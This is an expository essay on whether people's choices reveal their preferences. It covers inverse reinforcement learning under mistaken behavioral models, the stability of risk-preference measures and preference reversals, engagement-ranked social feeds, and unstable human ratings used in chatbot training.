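In practice, developers pick a behavioral model and hope that it is close enough. The model is bound to be wrong in places, because a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would, as Skalse and Abate point out, answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. The approach therefore depends on small errors in the model causing only small errors in the inferred reward.

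Some errors are harmless. If σ is 1 and the observer thinks it is 2, he will overestimate every difference in value by a factor of two, but he will still rank Nora's plans correctly. Even using the wrong formula for the softmax rule can be harmless. If the observer uses the version in which later choices are perfect, then in each situation he will recommend the action Nora takes most often, based on the reward he infers. If that action really is her best one, his advice will be right as long as her circumstances stay the same, whatever pattern her mistakes follow.

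If an observer assumes that a person never makes mistakes, and she once stays home by accident, he has to conclude that staying home is just as good to her as going.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can make the wrong action the most common one. The observer can also be wrong about things other than the choice rule. Suppose he thinks Nora's discount factor is 0.5 when it is 0.9, but knows her rewards for staying at home and for leaving the gym. From her behavior he will infer that she loses 0.2 points by setting off instead of 1, and gains 1.8 by staying at the gym instead of 1. These errors cancel out as long as nothing changes. Then the bus company introduces a fare worth three points to her. Nora should pay it, because she now loses four points on the trip but gains later visits worth nine. The observer thinks those visits are worth only 1.8 and tells her to stay home,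 so she loses out on five points.

An observer may also be wrong about which options a person had. For example, he may assume that a commuter rejected a shorter road when she didn't know it went through. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that this kind of error can be catastrophic.

### Planning to exercise tomorrow

Most IRL methods assume *exponential discounting*, with a constant discount factor. Psychologists have found that *hyperbolic discounting* usually describes people better. It gives a reward *t* steps away the weight 1/(1 + *kt*), which falls steeply at first and more gently later.

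*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1 point, exercising costs 16, and the later benefits are worth 30. With *k* at 1, the weights for the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before he joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 point, so he signs up. Once he has joined, exercising is the next step and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so he would rather go home. Every form of discounting except exponential can produce reversals of this kind.

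His choice depends on how he handles the conflict. A *resolute* person sticks to his first plan, so he joins and exercises. A *naïve* person joins but then goes home instead of exercising. A *sophisticated* person foresees that he would go home, so he doesn't join. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would wrongly conclude that the naïve man enjoys owning a membership card, since he paid for one and never used it, and could easily make the mistake of concluding that the sophisticated man cares too little about being fit to join.

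Even an observer who avoids this error and knows exactly how the naïve man discounts can't tell what the man would want if his plans were consistent. Another naïve man might get 1 point from joining, lose 1 by exercising and get no benefit afterwards. For both men, joining is worth one point more than going home, but once they have joined, exercising is worth one point less than going home. With σ at 1, each man joins 73% of the time and, once he has joined, exercises 27% of the time.

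With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the first man should join and exercise, for a total of 8.9 points, while the second should join, enjoy the card and go home. An assistant meant to help people overcome procrastination would need to distinguish between the two men, but their behavior is identical.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity affects every reward in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, unless the two forms of discounting give the same relative weight to the next step. They don't try to determine whether real people are resolute, naïve or sophisticated, so an observer has to settle that with other evidence.

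### Modeling the bias, or learning it

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much biases matter when inferring preferences. They simulated people who were, for example, shortsighted, too optimistic, or convinced that they could control chance events. In the simplest tests, each person moved around a random world with ten states and two actions, and an observer tried to work out which of 64 possible rewards the person had. When the observer treated a systematically biased person's mistakes as random, his conclusions could be worse than if he had ignored the behavior and kept his initial guess. A shortsighted person might walk to a small reward nearby because she couldn't see a larger one further off, and the observer would conclude that she didn't much want the larger one.

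Getting the type of bias right often made the inference much better, even when the observer was wrong about its strength. Sometimes an observer who mistook one form of shortsightedness for another still did better than one who assumed the mistakes were random.

Biased people's preferences could be easier to infer than rational people's, provided the observer had the right model of the bias. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four of the rewards tested, so watching her left the observer almost as uncertain as before. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and would otherwise merge. Watching her reduced the observer's uncertainty from four equally likely rewards to the equivalent of two.

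These results come from simulations because, as Chan and colleagues explain, researchers have no independent record of a real person's true reward to check the inferred one against. Asking people for it would require assumptions about how biases affect their reports. So the simulations show that a correct model of a bias would be valuable, but they can't show that anyone has found one.

Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases from data. They trained a neural network to act as the planner and learned the reward in a separate step. This required information beyond the observed behavior, either some examples with known rewards or the assumption that people are close to noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early version a promising first try. The method did only slightly better than simply assuming that people's mistakes are random, which Shah's team attributed to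 the network being a more brittle planner than an exact calculation.

Studying behavior where the reward is known is a promising approach because an observer can see mistakes directly. A chess player wants to win, so her blunders show how she plans. To infer her preferences from her choice of a job or a lottery ticket, the observer then has to assume that she plans in a similar way there. Neither her games nor these other choices can confirm this further assumption alone.

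### People who are still finding out what they like

The methods discussed so far treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. But someone new to a film service may watch a bit of everything before she realizes that she likes thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences while she is still learning them herself. She experiences how much she enjoys each film, but the observer sees only which films she picks.

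They first assume that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks toward zero. The observer can then do well simply by predicting that the best choice is whatever she picked last time. His total error will be at most slightly larger than hers. But he generally can't learn how she ranks the other options, just as he couldn't for the commuter who always takes the best road.

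The observer can learn more if the person he watches keeps choosing lesser options occasionally, with probabilities that follow a softmax rule and settle as her estimates approach the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error across the whole set of values then shrinks, provided she learns quickly enough and keeps trying every option. In the simplest case, he can estimate the values by counting how often she has chosen each option and applying the softmax rule in reverse. Her early experiments distort the counts, but they matter less as the record grows.

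Both results require her to learn successfully. The London commuters who had missed a better route until the strike don't fit either assumption, because they had stopped looking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their softmax learner isn't a model of limited human rationality, since her estimates must end up perfect. If someone settled early on the wrong film genre or road, the observer's estimate would still converge, but on a preference for whatever she had settled on.

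## Do preferences measured from choices behave like stable traits?

Inferring someone's preferences from her choices only makes sense if she has a settled ranking of her options. Risk preference, or willingness to take risks, is the best case for checking this because economists and psychologists have measured it in hundreds of ways, often repeatedly in the same people. If it is a stable trait, people who are more willing than others to take risks this year should usually be more willing next year, and different measures should mostly identify the same people as risk-takers.

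### From gambles to a number

In a common task, a participant makes ten choices between two gambles. The safer one pays €10 or €8, and the riskier one pays €19.25 or €0.50. In the first row both gambles have a 10% chance of paying the higher amount, and the chance rises by ten points a row until it reaches 100%. At some point it pays to switch to the riskier gamble, and the row where she switches indicates how much she dislikes risk. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), who used these payoffs in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, turn the switching point into a number with a standard utility function:

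$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\varphi}}{1-\varphi}$$

Here *x* is an amount of money and φ is the person's risk aversion. (If φ is 1, the function is ln *x* instead.) At φ = 0 she cares only about the average payoff and switches in the fifth row. At φ = 0.5, €16 is worth only twice as much to her as €4, and she switches in the seventh row. Anyone who switches in the seventh row has a φ between about 0.41 and 0.68.

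A second task offers a sure €9 or one of five coin tosses, which pay €7.50/€12, €6/€15, €4.50/€18, €3/€21, and €0/€24. Someone with a φ of 0.5 should pick the €4.50/€18 toss, a choice that implies a φ between about 0.42 and 0.60. This range overlaps with the range from the first task, so a single φ can explain both choices. If she had picked the €0/€24 toss, φ would have to be zero or negative, and no single value would fit both tasks.

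In the balloon task, each pump of a balloon on a screen earns a little money, which the participant loses if the balloon bursts before she cashes in. Her score is the average number of pumps. Participants usually don't know how strong the balloon is, so a high score can come from a taste for risk or from optimism about the balloon. Holzmeister and Stefan used a similar task with known odds. The participant collects boxes worth €0.50 each from a set of 100, one of which contains a bomb that destroys all her earnings. The best number to collect for a participant with risk aversion φ is 100(1 − φ)/(2 − φ), which is 50 boxes at φ = 0 and 33 at φ = 0.5.

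### Hundreds of measures compared

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled long-running surveys that measured the same people more than once. The data cover 358 measures of risk preference, 57 samples and 579,114 respondents. Some measures are self-ratings of *propensity*, such as how willing someone is to take risks in general. Others record the *frequency* of risky activities, such as drinking or smoking. The rest are *behavioral* measures, which are choice tasks like the ones above.

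To separate random error from real change, they fitted a curve to the correlations between people's earlier and later scores:

$$r_t=\rho\,[\,1-c\,(1-s^{t})\,]$$

The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in people's scores that isn't random error. A fraction *c* of that share can change over time, and *s* describes how much of that fraction persists from one year to the next. When *t* is zero, the bracket equals 1, so ρ is the correlation we would expect if people repeated the measure before they had time to change.

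The estimated reliability was 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for choice tasks. About three quarters of the differences between people's scores on a typical choice task are therefore random error. Even self-reports of mood and emotion, which people expect to fluctuate, were more reliable. The reliability of frequency measures varied widely, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical matters. For choice tasks it was consistently low, ranging from 0.33 for investment to 0.21 for insurance.

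The measures of risk-taking also correlated weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average, so one measure typically accounts for about 3% of the variation in another. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a study of similar measures, cites 0.5 as the minimum for two measures that claim to capture the same construct. Two self-ratings correlated at 0.41 on average, two frequency measures at 0.21 and two choice tasks at 0.20. Correlations between different kinds of measure were weaker, at 0.15 between choice tasks and self-ratings and 0.06 between self-ratings and frequency. The correlation between choice tasks and frequency was only 0.02, so people who took more risks in an experiment were hardly more likely than others to report risky habits.

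Some of this disagreement is weak evidence about preferences. As Bagaïni and colleagues point out, people need a car to drive dangerously, and heavy drinking may reflect addiction. But these explanations don't account for the low agreement between two choice tasks, which give everyone the same opportunities.

### A general factor that choice tasks barely share

An earlier study, *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017), found better evidence of a trait. The researchers gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, in day-long sessions. They borrowed a method from intelligence research, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Their statistical model had a general factor, R, that could affect every score, and seven narrower factors for things like health or investment. The model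 explained only 31% of the total variation in scores, and R accounted for 61% of that explained portion. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their R scores from the two occasions correlated at 0.85.

R is thus about as stable as a trait should be, but it explained little or nothing in the choice tasks. These tasks correlated at 0.08 with each other and 0.06 with self-ratings. The researchers also ranked all the participants on each task, and the rankings agreed barely more than random ones. A stricter version of the model kept only the best-fitting measures, which included none of the choice tasks. The best evidence for a lasting risk preference came from asking people about themselves, although economists have often preferred tasks with real money because answers to questions have no financial consequences.

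Bagaïni and colleagues confirm the gap between choices and self-ratings with nearly 400 times as many people. In their data, self-ratings correlated with reports of risky activities at 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 in the earlier study, where R extended to some of those activities. The weaker correlation makes it more likely that R depends substantially on how people describe themselves, though it is probably more than self-image. Frey and colleagues cite a review of impulsivity, a neighboring trait, in which ratings by people who knew the person correlated at about 0.5 with self-ratings and about 0.1 with choice tasks.

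### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Two tasks can give different measures of a person's preferences even when both use the same gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In one pair of bets, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

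In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in several such pairs, with imaginary money. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A person with one fixed ranking should ask more for the bet he would rather play. But 127 students, or 73%, asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. This mismatch is called a *preference reversal*.

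Carelessness can't explain the pattern. The students chose each kind of bet about half the time, so random slips should have produced reversals in both directions about equally often. But students chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot in 43% of cases, and did the opposite in 3%. They also felt as strongly about the choices they reversed as about the others.

A smaller experiment used real payoffs, a roulette wheel and long individual instructions, yet 11 of its 14 participants still reversed their preferences at least some of the time. In a transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred and buy that back for 400. These trades would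 leave him 150 points poorer with no bet to play, and they could be repeated.

The experimenters interviewed 11 participants and described this kind of trap to those who were slow to change their answers. Six revised an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the trap, and two refused. The nine who revised their answers evidently wanted to be consistent, but that doesn't show which of their two rankings, if either, was the real one.

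*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon (1979)*, by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, describes its experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Grether and Plott offered real money and tried to remove other features of the earlier experiments that might have caused the reversals, but the reversals persisted.

### Constructed preferences

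Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people pay attention to different things when they price a bet than when they choose between two. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win, because both are in dollars, and then doesn't lower it enough to account for the odds. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible losses affected only people's choices, and the size of the possible winnings affected only their prices.

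*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of such findings and described preferences as "often constructed—not merely revealed" when a researcher elicits them. A person forms a constructed preference when asked, from whatever the question makes salient. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if people rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked.

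A program that learned only from the choices of the student in the transcript would rank the safe bet above the long shot, while one that learned only from his prices would rank the long shot higher. Each could accurately predict new answers of the kind it learned from. Repeating either question would not reveal the conflict, because his price for the long shot varied between 500 and 650 points but was always higher than his price for the safe bet.

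Choices between a safe and a risky option also depend on how people learn the odds. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports an average difference of 18.7 percentage points between choices made after reading a description of the odds and choices made after discovering them by sampling outcomes.

Holzmeister and Stefan tested 198 students for the same inconsistency across four standard tasks, including the three with euro payoffs described earlier. On average, a single φ could explain a student's choices in both tasks for only 2.8 of the six pairs of tasks, compared with 1.3 for simulated people who chose at random. The average φ ranged from 0.39 in the coin-toss menu to 0.84 in a task that compared a gamble with sure amounts. A coin toss for €4.50 or €18 is worth about €10.40 at the first value and about €9.40 at the second.

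The students seemed to be aware that they were taking different risks in different tasks. Straight after each task they rated how risky their decision was, and their ratings tended to be higher where the estimated risk aversion was lower. Holzmeister and Stefan therefore hesitate to call the behavior inconsistent. People's preferences may shift from one task to the next, or the tasks may draw on different preferences that are each stable. Comparing the tasks can't settle this, because any test of stability has to assume that the tasks measure the same thing.

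*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six choice tasks in 1,507 people and favored the view that people construct their risk preferences as they choose. People's risk-taking relative to one another changed from task to task, and so did the fitted values of a more elaborate model of choice. This was partly because people used different strategies in different tasks.

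This doesn't mean that people make up all their preferences on the spot. Presumably almost everyone would rather win $16 than $4 at the same odds, however a researcher asked. But how much prize money they would give up for better odds changes with the way the question is asked, and φ is supposed to measure that tradeoff.

### Can measurement error explain the disagreement?

Random error lowers the correlation between two measures even when they capture the same thing. The standard correction is

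$$r_{\text{true}}=\frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}}$$

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two reliabilities. Their combined square root is the highest correlation that the measures could show if they captured the same attribute perfectly apart from random error. Applying the formula to the averages from Bagaïni and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much error could explain.

| Measures compared | Observed | Highest possible | Corrected |
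|---|---|---|---|
| Two choice tasks | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Two self-ratings | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Two frequency measures | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Choice task and self-rating | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Self-rating and frequency | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Choice task and frequency | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

The corrected correlation of 0.80 for choice tasks is very sensitive to the reliability assumed for them, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.34. With a reliability of 0.34, the corrected figure is 0.59. With 0.17, it is 1.18, which is impossible for a correlation. Frey and colleagues follow earlier advice to correct only measures with a reliability of at least 0.7. When they tried the correction anyway, all the correlations rose, but the gap between choice tasks and the other measures remained.

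Combining several tasks also reduces random error, because their errors partly cancel. One of Frey's narrower factors, which captured what the lottery tasks had in common, was not much more stable over six months than the separate tasks. This suggests that the tasks may partly measure a passing state of mind.

Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. This is evidence against measurement error as the main cause of weak agreement, though error could still lower all the correlations by a similar amount. The correlations in the last two rows of the table are harder to attribute to error, because they stay close to zero even after correction. Measurement error may be hiding a moderate link between choice tasks and self-ratings, and perhaps a narrow attitude to gambling for money, but it can't reconcile these results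 with a single risk preference that governs both lottery choices and smoking.

### Random choices that look like boldness

Errors can also push a score in one direction. Someone who flipped a coin in each row of the ten-row list would choose the safer gamble five times on average. With five safe choices followed by five risky ones, the formula gives a φ between about 0.15 and 0.41. If participants got bored and started flipping coins, a cautious one with a φ of 0.5 would seem to have become bolder, while one who cared only about average payoffs would seem to have become more cautious.

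Mechera‑Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, show that mistaking decision errors for risk preferences has produced false findings. Some studies reported that people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more averse to risk, and others reported the reverse. Across 30 studies and 62 estimates, the reviewers found no credible link. People with lower scores made more errors, and in most tasks random choices count as risk seeking.

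This reply removes a false claim about risk preference but adds no evidence that the attribute exists. A better model of errors would help, but the analyst would have to know which choices were errors, and the choices themselves don't show this. Random choice also can't explain why Lichtenstein and Slovic's students reversed their preferences much more often in one direction than in the other.

### Tasks designed to compare groups

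Experimenters designed many choice tasks to show how people in general respond to a change, such as a larger prize or a different description. A task can do this well and still rank individuals poorly. Suppose people's true number of safe choices has a variance of 1, and random error adds a variance of 3. The reliability is then 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. But the average of 1,000 participants would usually be within about 0.1 of the true average, which is accurate enough to detect most changes worth studying.

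Bagaïni and colleagues add that a laboratory task may be a "strong" context, so tightly structured that it overrides people's ordinary tendencies. Both points are good reasons not to conclude from a reliability of 0.25 that people have no lasting differences in their preferences. Neither point is evidence that such differences exist, however, so that evidence has to come from other measures. The two points are also of little help to an adviser or an AI assistant serving one particular person, since an accurate average doesn't reveal that person's preferences.

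### Do preferences settle with experience?

Plott drew a different lesson from the reversals. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, he concedes that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but says that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, he proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them. On this view, people's answers in an unfamiliar task reflect confusion at first and show what they want only later.

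Unlike the replies about random choices and group effects, this reply would rescue the construct if it were true, and it has some support. Researchers including Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, moved the bets into markets. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions, as random slips would be. The students who faced each bet three times in 1971 kept reversing, but they had little to learn from because they had seen the results of at most a dozen practice rounds before giving their final prices.

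People who become more consistent in a market may have learned new preferences there rather than discovered ones they already had. A bidder who repeatedly sees what a bet sells for may adopt the going price as her own valuation, or she might learn a rule, such as multiplying each prize by its probability. Either would remove the reversals. If people were discovering preferences they already had, those who practiced by choosing should end up with the same rankings as those who practiced by naming prices.

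The hypothesis also covers only decisions that people can practice. A weekly shopper finds out quickly whether she likes a new coffee. Few people choose a pension or a career often enough to learn this way, and the results may take decades. Even if Plott is right, what they choose the first time may be a poor guide to what they would want with more experience.

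## Do clicks and ratings record what people want?

People decide what to watch or read next many times a day, so they get far more practice at it than at choosing a pension. If practice makes choices a better guide to preferences, clicks and viewing times should be excellent evidence. Social media companies have largely treated them that way. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with each in any of ten ways, such as replying, reposting or spending at least two minutes on it. Chatbot developers rely more on people's ratings and comparisons of answers.

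### Potato chips and salad

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that a platform can make its users worse off while sincerely trying to please them. Their example is a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely have based the decision on what the guest ate.

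Their model splits a user into two decision makers. An impulsive self reacts to each post or video, and if it finds the item compelling, the user continues to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, a reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self may take over.

Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self until she has had enough, and it costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item she still wants more with probability *q*. The probability that an item hooks her impulsive self is *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*. If she opens the app, the expected number of items she watches, *T*, and the expected value of the visit to her, *S*, are

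$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the items she wants to watch. The second covers the items she watches after she has had enough, which give her nothing and leave her worse off by *W* each.

Suppose Priya watches short videos, with *v* at 2, *W* at 1 and *q* at 0.9. If *p* is zero, so that nothing hooks her impulsive self, she watches ten videos on an average visit and gains 10 points. If *p* rises to 0.9, she watches 19 videos and gains only 1 point. But she would also watch 19 videos, and gain 19 points, if *p* stayed at zero and the videos held her real interest for longer, with *q* at about 0.95. A platform that records only the length of her visits can't tell the two 19-video cases apart.

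If the platform kept making its videos harder to stop watching, her visits would grow to 20 videos each, and a visit that long would be worth nothing to her. If her visits grew any longer, she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, since a gripping video may also be a good one. Suppose that *v* is 2 + *p*, so that the videos get better as they get more moreish. Priya then does best when *p* is about 0.68. She watches 12 videos and gains nearly 15 points, more than she would with no moreishness. Her gain rises with the length of her visits up to that point and then falls. A platform that maximized the length of her visits would raise *p* until she was watching almost 30 videos and gaining nothing.

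Other data could help show whether people want what they watch. If visits get longer while fewer people open the app, the videos are probably holding people's attention without giving them what they want. The platform could also suggest a break after every few videos and see who leaves, which changes the conditions under which people choose. But it has to assume that a break lets people choose reflectively rather than on impulse, and Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the data alone can't establish this. The platform could also ask users how many videos they meant to watch, which means relying on something other than their behavior.

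The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. This seems right for someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app, but it is less obvious for someone who enjoys celebrity gossip and merely feels she ought to watch documentaries. And because the argument is theoretical, it shows that long visits are ambiguous but not how many users resemble Priya.

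### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking promoted with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each person both sets, mixed in random order, and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

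The chronological tweets serve as a baseline because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts may have asked for an angry feed. A difference between the two sets of tweets shows what the algorithm adds to that choice.

Milli and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations, based on how much scores varied among the chronological tweets. The algorithm's tweets expressed a good deal more anger than the chronological ones (0.47) and were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 each). After reading the algorithm's tweets, people felt worse about those opponents (0.17).

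People rated the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected only slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. An analyst would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which feed users preferred, depending on whether they measured time spent or ratings of political tweets.

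The researchers then simulated a feed based on the survey answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's top ten out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than Twitter's, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It reduced hostility toward the reader's own side but left hostility toward the other side about the same. The simulation may have had few civil tweets from opponents to promote, because it drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement.

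These results are evidence that engagement and stated wishes measure different things, but they don't show that the stated wishes are the genuine ones. People may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, and someone who enjoys insults may not like to admit it in a survey. The participants also answered questions about some twenty tweets in a row, and they were younger and leaned more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

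Researchers can test a stated wish by granting it and checking whether the person likes the result. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people compared a baseline feed with a feed built from an interview about what they wanted. They preferred the interview feed 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time. When people instead specified their wishes through a structured manual process, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. So a stated preference also depends on how someone asks for it.

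In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds. Their feeds differed from an engagement-maximizing feed even more than randomly ordered feeds did. They were also about as politically diverse as the engagement feed, which counts against the worry that people who get what they ask for will hear only from their own side.

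### A reply can be an objection

A platform has to decide what a click, a like and a reply each mean. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. The users reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model then labeled the values expressed in the posts available to them.

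Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's selection from those posts correlated negatively with their values (−0.15), so it tended to promote posts expressing values the user cared less about. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, whose correlation was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

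The users' own behavior suggests an explanation. The posts they liked or reposted matched their values reasonably well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to hardly did, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. People often reply to a post because it annoys them, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Ranking posts this way can show people more of what they object to.

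This explanation rests on only 961 labeled actions from 149 people, and few of those actions were replies. Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. If it is right, the problem is the behavioral model rather than engagement data itself. Likes and reposts seem to carry information about what people value, and a platform could give them more weight.

### Feeds that change their readers

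A recommendation system uses today's clicks to decide what people see tomorrow, whereas a commuter's choice of road doesn't usually change the roads. Epstein and colleagues describe a possible loop in which someone argues with a post, gets more posts like it, and argues with those too. The person would appear to want more and more of these posts, even though the algorithm had supplied them.

The feedback loop can also involve deliberate choices. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so over the years the algorithm has influenced even the chronological timeline used for comparison in the audit. Writers may also learn to produce the kinds of posts the algorithm promotes. Both effects would make the algorithm's total influence larger than the difference the audit measured.

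It is less clear whether feeds change people's attitudes permanently. In a 2023 study, Guess and colleagues altered the ranking of Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on users' feelings toward the opposing political party. This result is a reason not to assume that platforms can reshape people at will, but it doesn't rule out smaller changes in taste, such as coming to like a kind of video after seeing hundreds of them.

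Kleinberg and colleagues' model treats Priya's tastes as fixed. If her tastes could change, the platform's recommendations might make a wrong estimate of them accurate. For example, the platform might wrongly infer that she loves gossip and show her little else until she does. Her clicks would then confirm the estimate. Someone would still have to decide whether the platform should serve the tastes she has now or the ones she would have had without its recommendations, and more clicks wouldn't settle that.

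### Answers from people with no opinion

Rating something is more deliberate than absent-mindedly reaching into a bowl of chips, but people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same questions months apart, their answers on several political issues correlated only weakly. Many answered almost at random, which suggested that they had no stable attitude to measure. Researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

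Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that chatbot developers have the same problem with the ratings they use in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They think some ratings are reliable, because choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than giving an opinion on a policy, and raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality or appropriateness, on which developers increasingly want guidance.

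Researchers looked for evidence in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a request to a chatbot is. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", which was a greeting and an offer of help. Another gave 89 and then 15 to a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game.

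The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They called 25 non-attitudes, because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain such different scores for a greeting or a plain fact. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. One rater, for example, scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a chatbot that had only repeated the question. In the last case, the rater seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

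This is evidence that some ratings mean very little, but it doesn't show how common such ratings are. Ghafouri and colleagues picked the 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the share they classed as non-attitudes (25, or 57%) doesn't generalize to all ratings. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment of what a person could reasonably prefer. A rater might have scored the greeting by comparing it with other answers seen a moment earlier, or found it tedious by the third time.

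The paper's broader figures need even more care. It reports that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM received inconsistent scores, but the rater had seen the same answer twice in only 65 of the 136. In nearly all the others, the prompt was the same but the answers were different, so a rater who scored them differently may have been doing what the task requires.

### The same request in different words

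PluriHarms has no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests that meant the same thing in different words. They found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three of the pairs equivalent. In those three pairs, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. Both requests in one pair asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's output while defeating its safety systems, and one rater scored one version 100 and the other 0.

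The 16.7% depends heavily on which pairs were available. One of the three pairs was two harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, which nearly everyone scored close to zero. Without that pair, the figure would be 23%. Its two questions also differed, since one asked about senior executives in general and the other about the chief executive.

Another pair of requests was about finding weaknesses in an app. One specified that the researcher would not exploit them, while the other asked for detailed steps. Under the paper's own criteria, a stated safe purpose should make a request less harmful, so a careful rater could fairly score these two differently. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The reactor requests are therefore the strongest evidence that wording affects ratings, because 24% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart and it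 is hard to see a difference between them that would justify this.

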